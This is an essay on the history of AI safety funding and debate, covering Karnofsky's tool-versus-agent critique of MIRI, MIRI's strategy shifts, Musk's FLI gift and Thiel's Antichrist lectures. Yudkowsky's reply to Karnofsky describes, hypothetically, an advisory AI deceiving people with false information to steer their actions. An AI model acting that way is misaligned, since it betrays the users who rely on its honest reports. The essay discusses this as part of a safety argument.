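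Eliezer Yudkowsky admitted his mistake in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realizing that a working version of his 1997 AI proposals would have been deadly. He decided not to write any code until he knew how to do it safely.

This was a poor way to raise money. By his account, AI researchers and the public gave credit to people who had a program or said they needed only funding to write one, while anyone who admitted to not being ready lost standing. The essay is his own version, written six years later, but the Institute did cancel its programming language in 2003. There is no record of a donor asking for the change.

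### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

GiveWell (2010) had published Karnofsky's view that AI carried enormous risks but the Institute was not a strong choice for donors. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained his reasons at length on LessWrong, where the Institute's supporters would see them. According to the AI Alignment Forum profile *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became LessWrong's most-upvoted article ever.

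He had three main objections to the Institute's ideas:

- **A "Friendly" AI would still be very dangerous.** Suppose the Institute had an argument that its AI was safe, and 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked it. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster at more than 90 percent even then. The definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine might misunderstand the world, and nobody would have tested the theory before betting everything on it.
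- **The Institute ignored a safer design.** Google Maps compares routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the plan it has chosen. He thought a very intelligent tool was possible and could help people work out how to make agents safe.
- **The scenario was too specific.** Ordinary software might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

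He also doubted that the Institute was competent. It had published little research for its size, spent much of its time on popular writing and rationality training, and lost a large sum to theft. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive backers. After watching both speak at the Summits, he thought they disagreed with the Institute and might support it only for the Summit. Thiel's backing therefore did not help the Institute win his recommendation, which could have brought it many more donors.

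Karnofsky advised people who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund instead of donating to the Institute, so that it would have a reason to improve. None of the Institute's actual donors is known to have openly tried to change it by withholding money.

Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed with many of the complaints about management. Yudkowsky defended the research in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a tool would need the same safety experts as an agent, because it too would have to model the world and understand what its user wanted. A tool's advice could also do harm. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could check by hand that the protein would fold as predicted. If its programmers told it only to bring about good results, it might give people false information to make them act. He added that much software,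 such as a car's stability control, already acts without waiting for the user's approval.

Muehlhauser pointed out that agents would be more useful than tools, so people would have strong reasons to build them. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. He was right. Language models first spread as tools that answer questions, much as Karnofsky expected, but companies soon turned them into agents that carry out whole tasks. Karnofsky's third objection has held up better. Today's systems learn their behavior from huge amounts of data, whereas the Institute's early theory assumed that programmers would write out a goal for them.

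The critique probably sped up management changes Muehlhauser had already begun, but it did not move the research agenda in the direction Karnofsky wanted. Within a year the Institute had dropped the activities he considered distractions and used the freed time for the mathematical theory he expected to be irrelevant.

Karnofsky changed his position more than the Institute did. In a September 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had once assumed AI experts had good reasons not to worry, perhaps including the difference between tools and agents. He changed his mind after getting to know the field, seeing how it received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports from FLI's Puerto Rico conference. Tallinn's funding of the talks there therefore helped persuade Karnofsky, who led what became the field's largest funder.

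### The turn to mathematics

In April 2013, after taking advice from more than 20 people outside the organization, MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematics (MIRI 2013). It was unsure that more outreach would do much good, and Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI traced the decision to mid-2012, when Singularity University offered to buy the Singularity Summit. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (MIRI 2014) continued the policy, leaving most outreach to FHI, CSER, FLI and Stuart Russell.

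MIRI had practical reasons for choosing mathematics over strategic research such as forecasting how AI might develop. Good strategic work was hard to buy because few people could do it. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's fears about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, commented on one draft within hours of MIRI posting it. Research workshops cost only about $5,000 each, so MIRI could try the approach before hiring anyone.

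This list does not include donors' wishes. A charity might leave such a reason out of a public post, but other evidence also suggests that donors did not choose the subject. In 2011 Tallinn gave Karnofsky an example of the research he hoped to see, in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011). It was "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He also praised the Singularity Summit. The next year, the Institute sold the Summit and chose to study the logic of machines that reason about themselves. Tallinn still gave MIRI $100,000 in 2013.

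The amount of money donors gave mattered more than any instructions. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that the Institute put most of its effort into building a movement because a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year. Its income was then well below that. Yudkowsky wrote in the same debate that the Institute had survived long enough to find a good director only because donors had kept funding it. Support from Thiel and the others had allowed it to continue for years despite its mistakes.

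### Conditions on the money

Musk's $10 million affected research agendas directly, because applicants to FLI's competition had to fit their proposals to the subject he had chosen.

Open Philanthropy came closest to steering MIRI's research. When it decided against a larger grant in 2016, it said that after two years it would want to see better evidence for MIRI's mathematics or good results elsewhere, such as from a new machine learning program. MIRI had announced that program in May 2016, perhaps hoping it would appeal to funders. But Open Philanthropy made a larger grant in 2017 because of the mathematics, so MIRI got more money without giving up the agenda its funder had questioned.

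Donors who choose recipients carefully may not need to attach conditions to their grants to influence research. Thiel, Tallinn and several cryptocurrency investors gave to people whose arguments they already found interesting or convincing. Job applicants also selected themselves, since someone who thought AI's main danger was unfair lending would not have applied to the Singularity Institute. A lack of interference is therefore weak evidence that donors had no influence, and scholars have criticized the field most effectively on this point.

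### Killer robots in the headlines

Musk's gift to FLI in January 2015 drew far more attention than any earlier gift to the field. Several headlines presented it as a defense against hostile machines. The Christian Science Monitor ran *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), Jalopnik ran *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You*, and Engadget ran *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet*, a reference to the computer system in the *Terminator* films. The website ZME Science promised to explain how Musk would save people from "Killer AI".

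The articles were usually more measured. The Christian Science Monitor explained that FLI did not want to stop AI research, and quoted Tallinn comparing advanced AI to a rocket that needs steering as well as acceleration. Jalopnik's writer admitted that the plan was "more nuanced and less fun" than arming the public against robots. Business Insider (2015) correctly reported that most of the money would go to AI researchers and the rest to fields such as law and economics.

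Most of the 37 grants announced that July dealt with faults that AI systems already had, and none concerned a robot uprising. Fortune (2015) described the dangers as more practical than those in Hollywood films. But coverage did not improve everywhere. The Oxford Martin School, which housed FHI, published *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* on its website when FHI was about to share the largest grant.

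The headlines were wrong about the grants but closer to the truth about Musk, who had cited the *Terminator* films himself in 2014 and announced the gift with the joke "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I". FLI did not seem to mind the headlines. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, Galef (2015) included the Christian Science Monitor in a list of coverage on FLI's website. FLI was a volunteer group less than a year old and had good reason to welcome the publicity.

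Journalists could also misjudge what researchers believed because of a famous associate. The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, assuming he was a disciple of Kurzweil, who had helped create the Summit. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan recalls that the interview went badly because Yudkowsky was not a follower of Kurzweil or anyone else.

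### Researchers and the demon

In October 2014, three months before his $10 million gift, Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was "our biggest existential threat" and that its developers were "summoning the demon". Hartford Business Journal's *Elon Musk gives $10M to fight killer robots* presented the donation as Musk backing his warnings with money.

Several prominent researchers disliked this kind of talk. About two weeks later, Rodney Brooks, a robot designer and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, published an essay arguing that AI was a tool and not a threat. He thought people outside the field had mistaken progress on narrow tasks for progress towards machines with intentions. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In January 2016 the Information Technology and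 Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its mocking "Luddite Award" to people, including Musk, who warned of an AI apocalypse.

Other researchers rejected Musk's talk of AI as a demon but supported safety research. In *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), Thomas Dietterich, who won one of FLI's grants, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft doubted that machines would suddenly improve themselves beyond human control, but they wanted more work on software errors, cyberattacks and systems that follow instructions too literally. Musk's language had evidently not put most machine-learning researchers off the subject, since 48 percent of those who replied to a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks, and only 12 percent wanted it to give less.

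The donors hurt the field's image, and Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had too. It thought MIRI's blunt and unusual way of writing had made some AI researchers take the problem less seriously, or avoid it so that nobody would connect them with MIRI.

### Thiel's politics

Thiel's politics were controversial well before he stopped giving. In 2009 he wrote that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. He spoke in support of Donald Trump at the 2016 Republican convention, after his known gifts to MIRI had ended. By then Musk was the donor most people associated with AI safety.

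The link to Thiel came up later, mostly in writing about Yudkowsky's followers. In February 2021 Cade Metz of The New York Times published an article on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with them. Metz mentioned Thiel's support for Yudkowsky's institute while describing a community that tolerated far-right writers. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, objected that the article implied he held views he did not.

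Thiel's politics never defined the whole field, partly because its later donors had very different political views. Moskovitz and Tuna pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump. By 2025 some of Trump's allies were attacking AI safety as a left-wing cause.

### What scholars criticize

The broadest criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argued that the race to build AGI grew out of seven related ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority. They traced these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, rich believers funded both the companies building AGI and the groups warning about it, which drew attention away from harm that AI was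 already doing. They wanted engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which can be tested properly.

Funding records support part of this argument, since Thiel, Musk and Tallinn put money into both DeepMind and safety organizations. The argument is much weaker when it infers shared aims from shared origins. In a 2023 reply to an early version, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh pointed out that many transhumanists are on the political left. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), the writer Ozy Brennan objected that the label lumps together people who disagree about almost everything. MIRI now wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a single movement is working to build it.

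Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues made a narrower and more convincing case in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They described AI safety as a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Donors pay for much of this, so the same network can recruit newcomers, train them, fund their work and judge the results. Some early grants fit this pattern. Eight of the FLI awards in 2015 went to effective altruists, though most winners in that round were academics, and people outside the field could apply.

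The most direct testimony about pressure on researchers is from after the early period. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research. They reported that senior scholars had privately warned them that they might lose funding if they criticized leading effective altruists. This is evidence that researchers feared losing funding, but it doesn't show that anyone was refused a grant. A funder that pays for most of a field can create this fear without threatening anyone, and researchers who keep quiet leave no record.

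Medical researchers can measure how funding affects results by comparing drug companies' trials with independent trials of the same drugs. Nobody can make this comparison for early AI safety, because nearly everyone in the field depended on the same few donors. Neither critics nor defenders can therefore show whether the money changed any particular result. Rodrigo Ochigame had the same difficulty proving that technology companies controlled the 2017 ethics fund.

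### The charge that AI safety is a billionaires' project

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute. Critics feared that the specialists would steer lawmakers towards focusing on distant dangers and towards rules that suited the largest AI companies. Horizon replied that it did not direct the specialists' work.

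Opponents of regulation then took up the argument. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and a former colleague of Thiel's at PayPal, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its main requirements. This is a good reply to the claim about start-ups, but critics could still point to a real conflict of interest, because Tallinn and Moskovitz had both funded safety groups and invested in Anthropic.

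Some accusers named the wrong donor. During its legal fight with Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, asking about their funding and any ties to Musk. One of them, Encode, had campaigned for the California law. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk had no part in Encode's work and that OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not look good.

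Rich donors also fund opposition to strict AI laws. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start the political group Leading the Future, which began with more than $100 million, ten times Musk's gift to FLI.

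## Why Peter Thiel turned against AI safety advocates

In the summer of 2013, Thiel gave the keynote at the Effective Altruism Summit, one of the movement's first large meetings. Leverage Research, a Bay Area group that studied psychology and made very long-range plans for improving the world, organized the summit. Thiel helped fund Leverage and was still giving to MIRI.

Twelve years later he told an audience in San Francisco that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In Christian prophecy the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world shortly before it ends. Thiel has explained his change of mind several times since 2023, starting with a complaint about one institute and expanding it into a theory of history.

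### What Thiel remembered about the Institute

Thiel gave his account in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a blog post, transcribes the passage. He recalled that around 2003, people who thought about AI were mostly hopeful. They considered a machine smarter than people dangerous, but expected to make it friendly if they worked hard enough. The Singularity Institute, he said, had wanted technology to advance faster, with a little care. By 2015, he recalled, its people no longer seemed to be pushing, and it had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought it had gone from transhumanism, the hope of improving people through technology, to "something Luddite".

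MIRI's record supports only part of this. It did begin by trying to speed up AI, but Yudkowsky gave up that plan three years before Thiel's first gift. In 2015 MIRI was working on mathematics and was not campaigning to slow AI development.

In June 2013 Yudkowsky asked on LessWrong whether slower economic growth would give the world a better chance of making AI safe. He leaned towards yes, because researchers would have more time. Thiel, who was funding Yudkowsky's work, may have noticed this view, though it did not appear in MIRI's official work. Slow progress was what Thiel most disliked, and two years before the post he had published an essay, *The End of the Future*, complaining that technology was already advancing too slowly.

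At Oxford, Thiel cited Yudkowsky's April 2022 post *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* as confirmation. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, and should try to die with "slightly more dignity". Thiel gave the month but didn't mention that the post was published on April Fools' Day.

Yudkowsky ended the post with an imaginary reader asking whether it was an April Fool's joke. He replied that of course it was, then told the reader to decide by working out what was true. Many readers took the despair as real, and his later writing suggests they were right, so the post is good evidence of his pessimism despite its date. But it is poor evidence of Luddism, because he did not use it to ask anyone to stop building AI. He told safety researchers to keep improving the odds of survival, however bad these were, and used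 "dignity" as a measure of how much they improved them.

Better evidence for Thiel's view appeared in March 2023, two months after his speech, when Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He said governments should be willing to bomb a data center that violated the ban. MIRI has since made a halt to smarter-than-human AI its main aim. Thiel described MIRI's later position fairly well, but he dated it about eight years too early.

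### From stagnation to world government

Thiel set out a fuller argument on October 8, 2024, in two interviews with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford. He began by arguing that technology has slowed down almost everywhere except in computing, and that young Americans are not much better off than their parents were. He said the world has perhaps 100 times as many people with doctorates as it had in 1924, so even if science advances as fast as it did then, the average one achieves 1 percent as much. One explanation is that scientists made the easy discoveries first, but Thiel suspects this may be an excuse.

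Thiel thinks fear is an important cause of the slowdown in scientific progress. After 1945 people knew that science could destroy them, and they became wary of it. He concedes that this may have saved lives, since a world that had kept up the pace of the 1960s might have blown itself up by now. But he believes a society turns nasty without economic growth, because people can then gain only at one another's expense, and he expects it to end up under authoritarian rule.

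AI matters in this argument because Thiel sees little progress elsewhere. He told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in June 2025 that without AI there was "just nothing going on". But his expectations for it are limited. He compared it to the internet of the late 1990s in both 2024 and 2025, and told Douthat he was not sure it would end the stagnation.

The second Hoover Institution interview was about how fear could bring a tyrant to power. In the early twentieth century the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson each wrote a story in which the Antichrist takes over the world, but neither convincingly explained how. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons and later dangers provide the explanation, because people would never accept a world state for its own sake but might if the alternative seemed to be extinction. So the Antichrist "takes over by talking about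 Armageddon", the final battle in the Book of Revelation.

Thiel's modern example was Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which discusses global governance and very effective policing as protection against dangerous inventions. Thiel said that for AI, somebody would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He ranked a totalitarian world government alongside nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI weapons as an existential risk, and said it would be irreversible. He thought people should worry about it more than the other risks because almost no one did. He added that the Antichrist would probably appear to be a great philanthropist, perhaps even "an effective altruist".

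Thiel was still fairly generous to his opponents at this point. He told Robinson that if he had to score Silicon Valley's debate about AI, he believed "the effective altruists are winning the argument". He took the danger of autonomous weapons seriously. An enemy can jam the signal between a drone and its human operator, which gives armies a strong reason to make drones autonomous.

### From San Francisco to Nashville

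In September and October 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco for ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian nonprofit concerned with technology. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes the leaked recordings at length. Thiel said the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's legionnaires because they "argue for world government to stop science".

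The word "legionnaires" sounds worse than what Thiel seems to have meant. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes them as people who build treaties and regulatory bodies for good reasons, without knowing that they are helping a tyrant who will later take them over.

Thiel had been trying out the argument for some time. Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* describes a talk in Paris in which he complained of a "zombie" age with falling birth rates and too much yoga. He said modern people were so frightened of nuclear war, environmental disaster and runaway AI that they had become easy prey for the Antichrist.

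Thiel put the case in print in November 2025, in the first of two essays he wrote with Sam Wolfe for the conservative religious magazine *First Things*. *Voyages to the End of the World* hardly mentions AI. It follows the Antichrist through four works of fiction, from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) to the Japanese comic *One Piece*. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien invasion and kills millions of people in New York, which frightens the United States and the Soviet Union into forming a world government. A 1946 propaganda film about nuclear weapons presented the same choice between world government and destruction in its title, *One World or None*. Thiel and Wolfe prefer to ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?", because both answers are plainly bad and people will look for a third.

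In March 2026 Thiel took the lectures to Rome. According to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), he argued that the Antichrist might be an administrator who promises to manage the risks of AI, climate change or nuclear war. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reported that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous". The National Catholic Reporter noted that Catholic universities which had at first seemed involved denied any official part in the event.

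The second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, appeared that July. The passages that Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) translated are about the late Pope Benedict XVI, who Thiel thinks believed he was living in the last days. On Thiel's reading, Benedict suspected his former colleague Hans Küng of being the Antichrist. Küng was a liberal theologian who hoped that a shared ethic among religions would bring peace. He had nothing to do with AI, but he fits Thiel's argument because he offered the world unity and peace, as Solovyov's Antichrist does.

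Thiel was more direct in person at the Aspen Ideas Festival on June 30, where he accused Pope Leo XIV of unintentionally serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*). He argued, to laughter from the audience, that American politicians might listen to the pope but Chinese leaders would not, so only the United States would slow down.

In Nashville that autumn, Thiel said effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion" of the people who work on AI. Tuddenham (2026) points out in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that Thiel was by then also at odds with the industry's leaders. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed the call.

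### Does regulating AI require a world government?

Most AI regulation so far does not come close to creating a world state. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that require AI companies to assess risks, publish safety plans or report accidents. A legislature can repeal such a law, and a company can move. Even treaties with inspectors have not produced a world state. International inspectors visit chemical plants in most countries to check for weapons production, and those countries' governments remain independent.

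Thiel's answer, which he gave to Douthat, is that the US Food and Drug Administration already regulates medicines for the whole world in practice, because other countries follow its decisions. This is a fair complaint about timid regulators, but it weakens his case. A country can stop following the FDA whenever it likes, while an irreversible tyranny is supposed to be frightening because nobody can leave it. If deferring to a foreign agency were a step towards the Antichrist, most international cooperation would be too.

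Bostrom's paper was also more conditional than Thiel made it sound. Bostrom asked what would happen if a new invention let almost anyone destroy a city with cheap materials. He argued that only constant surveillance and effective global governance would then be likely to save civilization. He did not claim that such an invention exists, and he discussed at some length how a despot could abuse these powers.

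Whether AI is such an invention depends on how much equipment it requires. Training the most capable systems takes data centers full of specialized chips, which only a few companies make. Inspectors could count the chips without monitoring what anyone types, so a treaty on advanced AI would look more like nuclear inspection than like Bostrom's surveillance state.

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer chips, so a lasting ban would have to cover smaller and smaller computers, or the research itself. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, accept this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would also restrict research on more efficient methods. Thiel's worry is reasonable when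 applied to these proposals, because governments would have to police what scientists study, probably for decades, and would be tempted to use the same powers for other things.

But he aims it at nearly everyone who wants any rules, including a pope who has asked companies to build ethical limits into their products. His Aspen remark also fits poorly with the lectures, because if China will ignore the pope, the pope's campaign is not leading to a world government. Thiel could reply that China wins if regulation is partial and the Antichrist wins if it is complete. That would be consistent, but it would leave no acceptable way to regulate AI, which he himself has said is dangerous.

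Yudkowsky's published views also contradict the charge that he wants to stop all science. When he called for the ban in 2023, he said he might exempt AI systems that worked only on biology, if this did not complicate matters. He has long supported research on extending life and making people more intelligent. Bostrom told the website UnHerd in 2023 that it would be a tragedy if humanity never developed advanced AI. Thiel's description fits some environmentalists better than it fits either man.

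### Extinction against tyranny

Thiel says people should fear both dangers and fear tyranny more. He gives two reasons, and neither gets him to that conclusion.

Thiel says that nobody could undo a totalitarian world government. But extinction is at least as permanent, and people living under a tyranny might one day overthrow it. In *One Piece*, Thiel and Wolfe's own favourite example, the world government has ruled for eight hundred years, and the story is about pirates rebelling against it.

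He also says that hardly anyone worries about world government. He used much the same reasoning in 2007 to explain his gifts to the Singularity Institute, and effective altruists often choose causes this way. People can use this reasoning to decide where one more person's effort would do the most good, but not to decide which danger is greater. A shortage of research on a rare disease, for example, doesn't mean that the disease kills more people than cancer.

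Researchers on existential risk have also considered this danger. When Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper, he listed among such risks a repressive world regime and a misguided world government that stops technological progress. In 2008 he co-edited a book in which the economist Bryan Caplan warned that a world government could make totalitarianism permanent. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

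Thiel offers no such numbers, though the answer depends on them. If a treaty on AI cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by two percentage points, it would be worth having unless tyranny was more than two and a half times as bad as extinction. If it cut the risk of extinction by only one point, it would be a mistake if tyranny was more than half as bad. Thiel could defend the second set of figures, particularly since he expects AI to be only about as important as the early internet. But if AI is no more important than that, a pause would also do much less harm than he fears. His case that a pause is both unnecessary and ruinous therefore requires him to treat AI as much less important when he discusses its dangers than when he discusses growth.

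Thiel does not offer much of an alternative either. He told Robinson that he wanted a narrow path between the two disasters and that the first step was to think very hard. Reason reports that in San Francisco he refused to give a "systematic formula" and told his listeners to think for themselves.

### Defenders and critics

The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, concedes that the subject would sound wacky coming from the average investor, but asks readers to consider who is raising it. Lonsdale co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir with Thiel and has known him for almost 25 years. He points to two famous bets, Thiel's early investment in Facebook and early support for Trump. These bets show that Thiel is good at spotting what others miss, which is a reason to listen to him, but they are not evidence about the end of the world. *Peter Thiel’s second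 thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* makes a similar point, that a person can get rich from technology without any deep insight into the future.

Reason's reviewer found the lectures "surprisingly libertarian" and sympathized with the warning that governments grow by exploiting crises. Some people who work on AI safety share part of this concern. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that many safety proposals rely on centralized control and that the field should look for ways to manage AI that allow experiment and competition. Her argument does not involve the Antichrist, which makes it easier to discuss.

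Religious critics have objected to Thiel's theology. His main biblical support for the tyrant's slogan is a verse in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which people are saying "peace and safety" when sudden destruction comes. Commentators usually take this to describe complacent people. On that reading, the verse applies better to those who dismiss the dangers of AI than to those who warn about them.

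Douglas Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026) rejects Thiel's claim that nobody else talks about the Antichrist. Academics have written a good deal about the katechon, Paul's name for whatever holds the Antichrist back. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian at Villanova University, told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel thinks as if he were at war and sees anyone who is not helping as working for the enemy. Motycka concluded in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that, after about six hours of lectures in Nashville, Thiel had never delivered what he promised.

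The most serious criticism, from Lichtenberg, is that the theory shuts down argument. Evidence may settle a disagreement about whether a particular AI law is well designed, but there is nothing left to negotiate once one side has described the other as serving the Antichrist. Yudkowsky also uses strong language when he says that everyone will die if companies continue, but he is making a prediction about machines, and a critic can attack its premises.

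### Did Thiel's beliefs change?

Thiel's central beliefs seem to have changed less than his opinion of the people he used to fund. In 2007, while he was giving to the Singularity Institute, he already wanted to speed up AI and thought that only a totalitarian world state could stop it. His religious sources are not new either. According to Farrow, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel decades ago to the work of Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who wrote about the katechon. In June 2015, around the time he was losing patience with MIRI, Thiel wrote in his essay *Against Edenism* that "the forces of chaos and nature can and will be mastered", as quoted in Public Intellectuals Project's *Godly Capitalism and The Movement to Order*.

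Thiel probably never shared Yudkowsky's urgency. In *Zero to One*, his 2014 book on start-ups, he wrote that replacement by computers was a worry for the twenty-second century. A donor who believed this could support safety research as an interesting long-term bet without expecting it to interfere with anything. The disagreement mattered only once AI improved and the researchers began asking governments to act.

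So the Institute did change, though later than Thiel says, and it also became far more influential. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes a dinner in November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman as CEO. Thiel warned him that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe in his ideas. Thiel made almost the same accusation in Nashville three years later. In 2007 Yudkowsky had a handful of colleagues and no power over anyone, but by 2023 people who took his arguments seriously worked at all the leading AI companies, and Thiel had reason to think they could slow the technology down.

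Thiel may have ended his gifts for reasons other than a quarrel. By 2015 Musk and Open Philanthropy were funding AI safety, so it was no longer the kind of neglected cause that Thiel had said he looked for. That December he joined Musk and others in pledging money to OpenAI, which suited him better than MIRI because it planned to build advanced AI as well as study its dangers.

### Business and political interests

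Lichtenberg thinks Thiel's Antichrist looks too much like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir sells governments software for analyzing large amounts of data, and critics want closer oversight of how those governments use it. Thiel also has political interests, having backed Trump and paid for much of J. D. Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Some of Thiel's examples support Lichtenberg's suspicion. In San Francisco he included tax treaties and financial surveillance in his "Antichrist-like system" and complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money". He had told Robinson he wondered how high taxes would be in a world state no one could leave.

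It is also odd for Thiel to see a government that watches everyone as the great danger when he founded Palantir, a company that helps governments watch people. When Douthat suggested that the Antichrist might find such tools useful, Thiel replied that he did not think this was what he was doing.

Self-interest is a poor explanation of where Thiel's ideas came from, though. He had already co-founded Palantir when he made his first gift to the Singularity Institute, and his firm made a large profit from DeepMind while he was still supporting MIRI. His investments don't all favor one side, either. Founders Fund helped lead a funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, seven months before Amodei called for a slowdown. His interests may explain the timing. Nobody was close to regulating AI in 2015, so a theory that condemned regulators had little practical use. By 2025 it could help stop actual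 laws, and Thiel was presenting it in one city after another.

### The campaign against the Giving Pledge

Thiel has also attacked the way other billionaires give. The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, is a public promise by very rich people to donate most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. It has no legal force, and signers choose their own causes. Thiel never signed it, and in the San Francisco lectures he said he had urged Musk, who signed in 2012, to withdraw, arguing that Musk's fortune would otherwise go to left-wing nonprofits that Gates would choose. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Thiel had encouraged about a dozen signers to withdraw.

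Thiel's warning to Musk was wrong about the rules, since Gates has no say over what other signers support. A stronger concern is that a donor who leaves a fortune to a foundation loses control of it at death, and the professional staff who then spend it may have quite different politics. Signers who share this concern can address it without abandoning the pledge, either by giving while they are alive or by setting a date by which their foundation must close.

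The campaign is connected to AI safety because Open Philanthropy's main funders, Moskovitz and Tuna, signed the pledge in 2010. Effective altruism must look like the worst kind of philanthropy to someone with Thiel's views. It has trained staff, shared methods for ranking causes and plans for the whole world, and its biggest donors opposed Trump.

Even so, hostility to organized giving cannot have caused the original break. In 2010 Thiel asked a room of rich people to give more to unusual charities, and in 2013 he spoke at the effective altruism movement's summit. He liked the Singularity Institute because it was small, strange and short of money, which was no longer true of AI safety by the time he called effective altruists brainwashers.

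## Elon Musk from donor to owner of an AI company

In December 2015, eleven months after pledging $10 million to FLI, Musk helped found OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that planned to build AGI. His co-founders included Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, the software engineer Greg Brockman, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher whom Musk had helped hire away from Google. While FLI's grants paid other people to study the dangers of AI, OpenAI gave Musk a say in how a laboratory developed the technology. He had not gained this from his shares in DeepMind or his failed bid for the company.

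### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Google's Larry Page. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes the account he gave in court in 2026. Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. When Musk objected, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favors his own species. Musk told the jury he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and decided it was an open-source nonprofit, which would let anyone use and change its code.

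Max Tegmark of FLI heard a similar argument at a party in 2015 and described it in his book *Life 3.0*. In his account, Page thought that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that people should not hold it back. Musk and Page therefore disagreed about values as well as risks. If Tegmark described him fairly, even proof that AI would replace people might not have changed Page's mind.

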